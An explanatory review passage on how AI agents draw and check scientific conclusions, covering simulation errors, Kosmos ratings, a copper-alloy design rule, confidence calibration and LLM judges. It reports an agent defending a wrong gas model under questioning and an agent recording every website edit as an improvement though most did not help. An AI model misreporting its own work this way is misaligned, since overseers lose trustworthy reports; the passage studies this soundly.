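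In all three Claude runs with the open question, the agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's total time range. At 10 metres this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that the compact electron shower produces a sharper burst of early light. In fact, muons have the sharper burst. The electron share was higher because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the time range so that most of the rest fell into its first quarter. Photon count therefore had the same role as ring size in the band gap example.

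The pattern disappeared at 25 metres, where both kinds of event had only about four photons and both averages were 0.51. In a larger set of simulations the order reversed, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons. The agents noticed the separation fading and rightly limited their claims to short distances, but their explanation for the pattern was still wrong.

In the other Claude run, the background information falsely claimed that electrons produce more early light. The agent correctly rejected this claim on the evidence, as did the agents in the other four Claude runs. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and explained that the geometry gives muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spreads at 10 metres were almost the same, at 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The measure worked only at 20 and 25 metres.

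Eulig proposes a simple check for such cases, in which someone uses the explanation to predict which value will be larger under conditions the agent didn't use to support it, then runs the simulation under those conditions. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim. This check flagged four of the seven cases. To flag the other three, Eulig had to recalculate the results with the measure already known to work, which isn't possible when nobody knows the answer. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so flagging all seven cases doesn't show how well the checks would work on new ones. A wrong mechanism can also pass if it happens to predict the right direction.

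A prediction can also fail by chance. In one flagged Gemini run, the agent expected muons to have the wider spread, but the 50 simulated events of each kind at 25 metres showed the opposite. When Eulig pooled many runs, muons did have the wider spread at that distance, as the agent had predicted, so the check needs enough data for a clear result. The agent's explanation was still wrong, because most of the spread came from a few late photons and not from the length of the muon's track.

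The study shows that these errors happen but doesn't establish how common they are. It covers one problem, and Eulig alone classified the runs. The five required steps appear to prevent the errors in Claude, but four of the five Claude agents given those steps chose measures without proposing a mechanism, so they couldn't count as cases. Seven of the 21 runs that did not receive the formula were cases.

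Asking an agent to defend its explanation is a poor substitute for new data. *False Summit and Silent Drift* gives an example from another kind of simulation, in which a gas coats a surface.

In this 2026 study, a Claude agent put an inverted gas-density term into its model, and the surface filled up about 200 times too fast. The simulation still ran normally and conserved mass. Each time the researchers questioned the result, the agent defended it with arguments that were more sophisticated but no more correct.

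### How often Kosmos's interpretations hold up

The expert ratings of Kosmos's statements give a rough idea of how much accuracy a pipeline loses between analysis and interpretation. The experts confirmed 85.5% of the statements from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of the synthesis statements, which interpreted the two together. Mitchener and colleagues didn't show the experts the code or papers Kosmos had used, so the experts couldn't simply follow its reasoning.

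The experts could mark a statement as supported, refuted or unsure. If a statement marked "unsure" was unclear or incomplete, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate.

With only about 19 synthesis statements, the 95% interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 36% to 77%. The difference in accuracy between them and the other statements is still unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). However, the test assumes the statements are independent, and statements from the same report may share an error.

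The ratings don't show how many of the refuted statements were overinterpretations and how many were ordinary mistakes. Mitchener and colleagues report that evaluators found Kosmos prone to "excessively strong claims", which seems the better explanation for the low synthesis score. They suggest that the score comes from confusing statistical significance with scientific value, but this doesn't quite fit the rating design, because a trivial statement can still be accurate.

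In one of the published discoveries, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in 17 mice, some of which had been cooled, and found higher levels of several nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, in the cooled ones. Cells can recycle nucleotides from existing parts or make them from scratch. Kosmos found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for making new ones, and concluded that the cells were recycling. But the data recorded levels at a single moment, and distinguishing the two routes requires measuring rates over time. Mitchener and colleagues point this out and don't treat the conclusion as definitive.

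Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. Even at the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of them would be wrong, so readers would still have a lot to check.

### The "universal" rule for copper alloys

*Catalysis AI Agent Guides Discovering the Universal Design Principle* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an unusually broad rule for copper single-atom alloys, in which isolated atoms of another element, the dopant, sit in the copper surface. These catalysts use electricity to turn carbon dioxide into products with two or more carbon atoms, such as ethylene and ethanol. The rule predicts from the periodic table how well a dopant will work.

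The experimental evidence consists of about 80 data points from about 50 studies, covering 29 dopants, or fewer than three per dopant on average. Most of the data points come from one type of reactor, a flow cell with an alkaline solution. The outcome is the *Faraday efficiency*, the share of the electric current that goes into the desired products.

The researchers calculated the energy barrier to joining two carbon atoms on each alloy, expecting lower barriers to go with higher efficiency. They found no significant correlation across all the alloys. They gave the results to an LLM agent, which suggested sorting the dopants into classes first. Several of the five classes, which were based on how carbon-containing fragments bind and react, showed strong linear relationships.

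The classes have some chemical justification, but the researchers defined them after seeing that the overall correlation had failed. Eight of the 29 dopants are rare earths, which the researchers later used as a test. If the five classes came from the other 21, each had about four dopants, and a straight line can fit four points quite well by chance.

The rule itself is a formula for a number φ, which predicts how strongly carbon monoxide binds to the dopant:

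$$\varphi = |10 - N - \chi + c|$$

N is the dopant's column in the periodic table, χ is its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons), and c is a correction. For yttrium, in column 3 with an electronegativity of 1.22 and no correction, φ is 5.78. For dopants in columns beyond 10, the formula omits N.

Wang and colleagues built the formula in stages. The column alone explained 53% of the variation in calculated binding strength, and adding electronegativity raised this to 77%. They then looked at the remaining outliers and added the correction c for five elements (chromium, manganese, iron, palladium and platinum), which raised it to 94%. The correction has a physical rationale in the elements' electron shells, but the figure is this high partly because the correction was made to fit those outliers. The 94% also covers only the link from φ to binding strength. Predicting a catalyst's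 performance also requires the links from binding strength to the energy barrier and from the barrier to efficiency.

Wang and colleagues did test the rule further:

- **New elements, by calculation.** The formula also described carbon monoxide binding for rare earths and alkaline earths. This is the best evidence that it extends beyond the original dopants, although it tests only the first link.
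- **Rare earths, from the literature.** The calculated barriers followed the trend in measured efficiency for seven elements. Those measurements were already in the collection that the project started from, so this wasn't a blind test.
- **One new catalyst.** The researchers made copper doped with yttrium and measured an efficiency of 60%, close to the predicted trend.
- **Pairs of dopants.** A published silver–nickel catalyst fitted the rule. The most promising new pairs, nickel–zinc and rhodium–zinc, remain predictions.

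The yttrium result is encouraging but is a weak test of the rule. The average efficiency in the original data was already above 50%, so a new alloy could easily reach 60% even if the rule were wrong. The experiment also used a different type of reactor and solution from most of the source data. X-ray measurements showed yttrium bonded to oxygen as well as copper, possibly because some of it had oxidised in storage, whereas the calculations assumed yttrium atoms in a metallic copper surface. A stronger test would be to make several alloys the rule ranks high and several it ranks low, then measure them all alongside plain copper under the same conditions.

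The paper mentions several exceptions, including magnetic dopants such as iron and cobalt, which deviate strongly from the line for their class. The calculations also simplify the effects of the solution and the electric field. Yet the abstract says the rule allows "rapid and qualitative evaluation" and is "fully supported by most of the experimental references", and a later passage says it enables direct prediction of experimental performance from the dopant's properties alone. The press release, Tohoku University's *AI Agent Accelerates Catalyst Discovery For Sustainable Fuel Development* (2026), goes further and describes an experimental test that extended the approach to other types of metal dopant, although the only new experiment in the paper's main text used yttrium.

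*AI agents as co-designers of catalysts* (2026), a commentary on the work, warns that an unguided agent "may overinterpret its findings". The agent's contribution here was a modest, sensible suggestion to sort the dopants before looking for a trend. The people who reported the work chose the word "universal" for the title of their paper.

A design rule can state from the start where it applies. In *Rules Describing CO2 Activation on Single-Atom Alloys*, Rivera-Arrieta and Foppa (2025) calculated how carbon dioxide binds at 780 surface sites on copper, zinc and palladium alloys. They then used subgroup discovery, a method that searches for conditions under which an outcome is common, to find sites where the molecule's bonds stretch the most. Each rule sets limits on a few measurable properties, so a chemist can check whether a new site falls within them. These rules rest on calculations and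 cover only the first step of the reaction. A copper rule in the same style might read: "Within a given class of non-magnetic dopants, those with lower calculated barriers tend to give more multi-carbon products, mainly in alkaline flow cells."

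## Confidence labels and their calibration

A design rule can fail even within its stated range, so anyone about to spend a month making a compound also wants to know how likely the rule is to work. Pipelines usually attach a confidence label such as "high" or "90%", which readers can easily confuse with other numbers in the same output.

Suppose an agent builds 40 matched pairs of molecules that differ only in group X. Adding X lowers the band gap by 0.15 eV on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 eV across the pairs. When asked for its confidence that X lowers the gap, the agent outputs 95%.

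| Number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.003 | How often would chance alone produce a mean change this large if X had no average effect? |
| Effect size | −0.5 | How large is the mean change compared with the spread of the changes? |
| Stated confidence | 95% | What does the model output when asked how sure it is? |
| Chance of success | about 69% | In what share of similar compounds will adding X lower the gap? |

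The last figure assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread seen in the pairs. A chemist needs this figure rather than the p-value. With 4,000 pairs and the same mean and spread, the p-value would be practically zero, but X would still lower the gap in only 69% of compounds. If success means a drop of at least 0.1 eV, the figure falls to 57%.

The data strongly support the claim that X lowers the gap on average, but not the claim that it will do so in the next compound. The model's 95% confidence may be right if it refers to the average effect. A confidence label is only meaningful when it includes the outcome it refers to, and "high confidence" usually appears without one.

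### Scoring stated confidence

The *Brier score* compares each stated probability $c_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the claim is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always stating 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a claim has a true probability p of being right, the average penalty for stating c is

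$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero only when c equals p, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The second term remains even when c equals p, and it is largest when p is 0.5. Brier scores from easy and hard sets of claims are therefore not directly comparable.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the claims into groups by stated confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

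$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Labels can have a low ECE and still not help anyone choose between rules. If half of a pipeline's rules work and it labels every rule 50%, for example, its ECE is zero, but the labels are all the same. A third measure, *AUROC*, shows how well confidence separates correct claims from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every correct claim ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than random order.

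### AgenticPosesRanker's ten labels

*AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three. A drug molecule can fit into a protein's binding pocket in many positions, called poses. The paper's agent, which runs on GPT-5, picks the most realistic of up to 20 candidate poses using measurements such as hydrogen bonds, depth in the pocket and strain. Crystal structures show the true pose, so every choice can be checked. The system doesn't write design rules, but its reports likewise contain a conclusion, reasons and a confidence label.

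The agent chose correctly for five of ten proteins:

| Label | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% | 0.9 |
| Medium-high | 0 of 2 | 0% to 66% | 0.8 |
| Medium | 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% | 0.7 |

The probabilities in the last column are an assumption, since the agent gave only words. They lead to these scores:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{2(0.1)^2 + 2(0.9)^2 + 2(0.8)^2 + 3(0.3)^2 + (0.7)^2}{10} = 0.368$$

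$$\text{ECE} = 0.4\,|0.5-0.9| + 0.2\,|0-0.8| + 0.4\,|0.75-0.7| = 0.34$$

Always stating 0.5 would have given a better Brier score, 0.25. No set of assumed probabilities can score below 0.25 on these ten cases, as long as "high" is assigned at least as high a probability as "medium-high", and "medium-high" at least as high as "medium". The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the assumed probabilities, is 0.38, slightly worse than random order.

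Ten cases are very few, however. The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula, which suits small samples. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ of n cases, with z = 1.96, it gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The three intervals overlap widely, so the data can't show that "medium" is more reliable than "high". ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Even if the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 were correct, groups of this size would produce an average ECE of about 0.18. The evidence that the labels are too high overall is somewhat better, because an agent with those true probabilities would get five or fewer of the ten cases right only about 3% of the time. Khiari and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the labels, and they conclude that ten cases are too few to assess calibration.

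Khiari and colleagues found that the agent had no way to convert its own caveats into a lower confidence label. Its worst choice, for the enzyme carbonic anhydrase 2, was a pose 5.28 ångströms from the true position, although another candidate was within 0.96 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The agent labelled its confidence in this pose "high". The pose had the best interaction score of all 20, sat deep in the pocket and didn't overlap with the protein. The same output included warnings that the strain energies looked unrealistic and that water molecules could affect the ranking. The label matched how clearly the pose led on the available measurements, which weren't enough to identify the right pose.

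The agent gave the same warning about strain in all four runs that the paper describes in detail, two of which were right and two wrong. Lowering the confidence label whenever a caveat appears would therefore not have distinguished the right runs from the wrong ones. Acting on the caveat would be more useful, for example by adding the water molecules and checking whether the same pose still ranks first.

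### Confidence on hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*.

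Those question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, that varies only the difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and current age, then estimates their age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability for each estimate, so the researchers could score each stated probability without waiting for an outcome.

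When the guess had to be within one year, the average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than accuracy did. Michael and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, it will stay closer to its average when accuracy is very low or very high.

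The slope of overconfidence against difficulty measures how much a model's overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A model with the same confidence on every question would have a slope of about 1, because only its accuracy would fall. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed, and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
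|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The two groups made almost equally good guesses, and the best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%. They differed mainly in how well they judged those guesses. The researchers suggest that reflecting before answering helps, as it does in people, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reflection from other differences between the models, such as size.

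These results are encouraging for newer models, but hard questions are easy to recognise in LifeEval, because a guess that must be within one year is obviously less likely to be right than one with 20 years of leeway. In a pipeline, "Does X lower the band gap?" looks the same whether the summary comes from 20 molecules or 2,000, unless the earlier agent passed on the number. The question also doesn't mention that ring size might explain the difference. If confidence responds too little even to visible difficulty, it will probably respond less to difficulty that the summary leaves out, and overconfidence would then be greatest for the rules with the weakest support.

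### Search results and invented data

Agents can also become more confident simply because they have consulted something. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They then compared the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings:

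| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it used Python. Xuan and colleagues think this is because a failed program produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats the fact that it searched as evidence that its answer is right. This explanation is plausible for pipelines too, since a literature agent can almost always find a paper that seems to support a proposed mechanism.

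However, the study can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the question type, because it tested search only on factual questions and Python only on mathematics. Python also didn't make the model well calibrated, as the model's confidence in wrong answers was still close to 0.9. Search may have improved calibration overall, despite its effect on wrong answers. Without search, the model was right on only 15.5% of the Natural Questions, so its confidence was probably about 70 points too high. After training with search, it was right on 43.1% and the ECE was 0.53.

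An agent may also act on data that don't bear on the question. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models whether the price of an asset would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when they had only the question, and in 54.0% when they also had a panel of technical market indicators.

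In another comparison, they gave a probability 24.5% of the time without a panel, 37.6% with a genuine panel and 36.8% with a panel in which every figure was invented. A professional-looking panel raised the rate, but the truth of its contents made no detectable difference.

Aggarwal describes these responses as commitments, but most were cautious. In the first experiment, only 7.5% of responses with the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. An answer of 53% to a coin-flip question is reasonable, but it becomes a problem in a pipeline if the next agent learns only that the price should rise. The effect also varied a lot between models. Three of the twelve responded strongly to the panel, two responded weakly, four never gave a probability with any panel, and three gave one regardless of the evidence. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its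 results need replication.

One test of a pipeline's confidence labels requires no laboratory work. A user could ask for a design rule about hydrogen output and supply a detailed summary that contains only orbital energies, which hardly correlate with output in the photocatalyst library discussed earlier. If the confidence label is as high as with relevant data, it mostly reflects the presence of a summary.

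Aggarwal also got better results by having the models first classify whether the question was answerable. The models called it unpredictable 90% of the time and then gave a probability in only 0.4% of those cases. A pipeline could similarly have an agent decide whether the data can support the requested rule before any agent writes one.

### Recalibration and training

The most direct remedy for overconfidence is to correct new labels using the outcomes of past ones. If 50 rules had a 90% label and 30 of them held up, the pipeline can show 60% the next time the model outputs 90%. With less data, it can fit a simple formula such as *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every stated probability c, log(c/(1 − c)), by the same number T. A T above 1 moves every probability closer to 50%. With T = 1.5, 95% becomes 88%.

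Xuan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their trained search agent and found little benefit. On Natural Questions, the ECE fell only from 0.528 to 0.500. They had fixed T at 1.5 instead of fitting it to past outcomes, so this wasn't a strong test. But even the best T could not have fully fixed the problem, because temperature scaling never moves a probability from above 50% to below it, and the agent was right only 43% of the time. The method also keeps the claims in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stayed at 0.600. This kind of recalibration corrects the general level of confidence without adding information about which claims are right. For AgenticPosesRanker, the best correction that keeps the labels in order would replace all three with 50%.

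Recalibration also needs past rules that resemble the new ones. A correction fitted to textbook chemistry would probably leave the confidence labels on novel rules too high because of the hard-easy effect. The correction may also stop working when the model changes, and Khiari and colleagues warn that a provider can update a model such as GPT-5 without notice.

Another approach is to train the model to state better probabilities. Xuan and colleagues gave their agents a reward for each answer, based on whether it was correct and how confident the agent was. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

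$$y - \lambda (q-y)^2$$

The second part is the Brier penalty, and λ sets its weight. These are the results on Natural Questions for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Full Brier penalty (λ = 1) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| One third of the penalty (λ = 1/3) | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separate scales for right and wrong answers | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

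The full penalty gave excellent calibration but halved the accuracy. An agent that gives an answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. An agent that reports its true probability p of being right earns p² on average. Raising that probability from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 if only correctness counts. On hard questions, it is easier for the agent to learn to report low confidence than to learn the answer.

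The last row of the table shows the researchers' own solution, which keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

$$\text{right: } 1 + \beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] \qquad \text{wrong: } -\beta_2 q^2$$

A right answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. The two weights need to be equal, however. The confidence that maximises the expected reward is

$$q = \frac{p\,\beta_1}{p\,\beta_1 + (1-p)\,\beta_2}$$

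This equals p only if β₁ = β₂. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 33%.

The new reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but an ECE of 0.303 is still high. A similar agent trained to use Python had an ECE of 0.057 on MATH-500 and 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024 problems, so training didn't remove the gap in calibration between easy and hard questions. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a large set of questions with answers that a computer can check. Such questions exist for trivia and mathematics but not for new design rules. Xuan and colleagues tested only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and don't know whether the results apply to larger models or longer tasks.

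Training can also fail when the required output format changes. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 artificial cases, mostly about things like dice and coins, and it stopped giving probabilities on the original unpredictable market questions. The model kept this behavior only when the response format left room for reasoning. In one run of a variant of the training, it gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable questions. Pipelines often require agents to fill in fixed fields, so it is worth leaving space for reasoning before the confidence field.

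### Confidence from records and fixed criteria

A pipeline can also estimate confidence in a new rule from a record of past rules instead of asking the model. For each past rule, the record would list facts known at the time, such as the number of molecules, the kind of claim and whether the test used new data. The pipeline would later add whether the rule held up. The confidence in a new rule is then the share of similar past rules that held up.

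Experts confirmed about 58% of the Kosmos statements that interpreted data and literature together. As a rough estimate, confidence in a new statement of this kind could start at that rate, however certain the statement sounds.

In AgenticPosesRanker's results, the number of candidate poses predicted success better than the confidence label did. The agent chose correctly for all four proteins with fewer than 20 candidates but for only one of the six with 20, which makes sense because choosing among more candidates is harder. Khiari and colleagues report a similar correlation but treat it as exploratory, because they examined several possible predictors in only ten cases. It would need testing on other proteins before anyone relied on it.

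They suggest other sources of confidence outside the model's own judgment, including how much the answer varies between repeated runs and how far the chosen pose leads on each measurement. The size of the lead needs careful interpretation, because wrong choices led by more on interaction quality (1.90 standard deviations above the average candidate) than right ones (1.21). A large lead on one measurement may mean that the measurement is misleading.

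Records of test results are useful only if they include failures, which ChemNavigator's paper doesn't report. The records will also be biased if a laboratory tests only high-confidence rules. The laboratory could then learn how often these rules fail, but not how many good rules the system had ranked low. It could estimate that number by also testing a few low-ranked rules chosen at random.

Where there are too few outcomes to estimate a probability, a label can report which tests a rule has passed:

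| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Observed | The difference appears in the dataset and survives correction for the number of tests. |
| Controlled | It also appears in matched pairs. |
| Replicated | It appears in new molecules that played no part in proposing the rule. |
| Measured | A laboratory has confirmed it for molecules within the stated range. |

Ordinary code can assign labels such as "replicated" from the stored results, so persuasive wording can't raise them. Readers can also use these labels to decide what to do next, which they can't do with "medium-high". But the probability that a "replicated" rule will work is unknown until someone counts how many replicated rules hold up. Pipelines also need to enforce the criteria for each label strictly, which ChemNavigator failed to do for its amine and cyano rules.

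### Too few outcomes

All of these remedies except the fixed criteria need known outcomes, and novel rules have hardly any. If 18 of 20 rules with a 90% label prove correct, the Wilson interval for their true success rate is 70% to 97%. With 90 out of 100, it is still 83% to 94%. ChemNavigator produced six rules in four runs, and repeating the runs on the same data would mostly produce the same rules. Each outcome also requires more than one measurement, since a single compound can't show whether a rule holds on average.

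Well-known rules are easier to collect than new ones, but they are a poor test of calibration. A model that remembers from its training data that ethers raise the HOMO will state high confidence and be right. Its labels could look well calibrated on a hundred such rules without showing whether they would be calibrated on rules that aren't in any textbook.

Calculations can provide more outcomes for checking calibration. ChemNavigator could record a probability for its prediction about each molecule before running the calculation, and could collect hundreds of outcomes in an hour. This would show whether the system can predict the results of its own quantum chemistry program, which is a useful minimum requirement. It would not show how often those results match laboratory measurements.

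### Using labels to rank rules

Labels with the wrong probabilities can still help a laboratory decide which rules to test first. Suppose a pipeline labels 20 rules 95% and another 20 rules 85%, and 8 of the first group and 2 of the second turn out to be right. The calibration is very poor (ECE 0.65), but a laboratory with time for ten tests would find four good rules on average by choosing from the first group, compared with 2.5 by choosing from all 40. The AUROC in this example is 0.70. Xuan and colleagues found nearly the same values in a real agent before calibration training, with an ECE of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.70 on another set of factual questions.

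A ranking is enough when the number of tests is already fixed. But deciding whether a rule is worth testing at all, or safe to use untested, requires knowing its actual chance of success. An expensive synthesis may be worthwhile at a 95% chance of success but not at 40%.

A good overall ranking can also be useless for new discoveries. In the example, the 20 rules with the higher label might all be familiar chemistry and the other 20 all new. The labels would then separate known rules from new ones but give no help in choosing among the new ones, which are all labeled 85%. Testing whether a pipeline's labels can pick out good new rules requires calculating the AUROC on new rules alone.

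## When agents check their own conclusions

Few pipelines have enough known outcomes to calibrate their confidence labels, so many have an agent review each conclusion instead. A review is more useful if the reviewer has information the first agent lacked, or at least makes different mistakes.

### Four kinds of check

Take the earlier example of 200 compounds, where those with group X had a band gap 0.48 eV lower only because most of them had large rings. An agent has turned this difference into the rule "add X to lower the band gap". A pipeline could check the rule in four ways:

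| Check | What it adds | Likely result here |
|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its claim | Another pass over the same text | It may notice a wrong sign, but it starts from the reasoning that produced the rule. |
| A second instance of the model reviews the claim | A fresh start, without the first instance's reasoning | It may question the rule, but it will tend to miss what the first instance missed. |
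| A different model reviews the claim | Different training, so partly different knowledge and blind spots | It may suggest ring size as an explanation, but it can't test this from a summary. |
| A tool recomputes the result | Numbers taken directly from the raw data | It gets 0.48 eV again, unless someone asks it to compare compounds with the same ring size. |

*Self-validation* is checking by the model that drew the conclusion, or by agents that share its data and assumptions. Many such checks can all repeat one mistake. Only a tool adds evidence about the compounds, but it tests only the hypothesis it is given. Here it would be best for a different model to suggest ring size and for a tool to test that suggestion.

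### Two approvals with the same mistakes

Suppose a pipeline produces 100 claims and 20 of them are true. A reviewer approves 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, which makes 18 true and 24 false approvals. The chance that an approved claim is true is therefore

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

Now add a second reviewer with the same approval rates, and keep only the claims that both approve. If the two make their mistakes independently, both will approve 0.9² = 81% of the true claims and 0.3² = 9% of the false ones. If they make identical mistakes, the second reviewer approves exactly what the first did and changes nothing. Real pairs of reviewers will usually fall somewhere in between:

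| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Both approve a true claim | Both approve a false claim | Chance that a claim with two approvals is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81% | 9% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 19.5% | 52% |
| 1 (identical) | 90% | 30% | 43% |

A single check that approves 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones would reach 82%, better than any of these pairs. Improving one check can therefore be more useful than adding another.

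A pipeline's developers can measure how often two reviewers make the same mistakes. They could run the pipeline on simulated data with no real effects, so that every rule it produces is false, and give 100 of these rules to both reviewers. If each reviewer approves 30, there should be about nine rules that both approve if the reviewers are independent, and 30 if they are identical. The developers would also need to include some true rules, because a reviewer that rejects everything would make no mistakes on the false ones.

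### Self-preference

Reviewers may also favour text that resembles their own, a tendency called *self-preference*. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models can recognise their own writing, and that stronger recognition goes with stronger self-preference (cited in Park and Choi, 2026, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*). Wataoka and colleagues proposed a related cause the same year, linking self-preference to *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model (cited in Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026, *EO-Agents*). A model's own output has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that favours familiar text will favour its own.

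More recent measurements show that self-preference isn't universal. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions. Two other models scored the answers, and answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale counted as equally good. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline taken from pairs in which neither answer was its own.

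| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear preference. A self-preference score near zero doesn't always mean the judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored close to zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer when the order was swapped, so position decided nearly all its verdicts.

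The baseline shows how consistently a judge chooses between other models' answers, but it doesn't correct for the judge's own preferences. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. The definition of "equally good" also depends on two language models. Human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

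For a pipeline, the size and direction of the preference matter more than its source, and a model's capability predicts neither. This study also used questions such as how to clean a showerhead, so the results may not carry over to scientific claims. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by only 31.5% on average.

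### Reading about a result and measuring it

An unbiased reviewer can still lack the information it needs. Park and Choi tested this with an agent that repeatedly edited a website's signup page to attract more signups. A simulator counted the signups from each version, using features such as page size, text length and the number of steps. The agent had no access to the simulator, and the researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each edit:

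- **Self-report:** keep the edit if the agent gives a reason why it should help.
- **Stronger judge:** a more capable model reads the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject by default.
- **Measurement:** keep the edit only if the simulator counts more signups.

Each method had three runs of six edits. The page started with an average of 33.3 signups.

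| Method | Unhelpful edits kept | Helpful edits kept | Best page (signups) | Final page (signups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measurement | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its edits didn't increase signups. In one self-report run, the first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three, standard marketing ideas such as a customer testimonial, reduced signups to 91, but the agent recorded all six edits as improvements.

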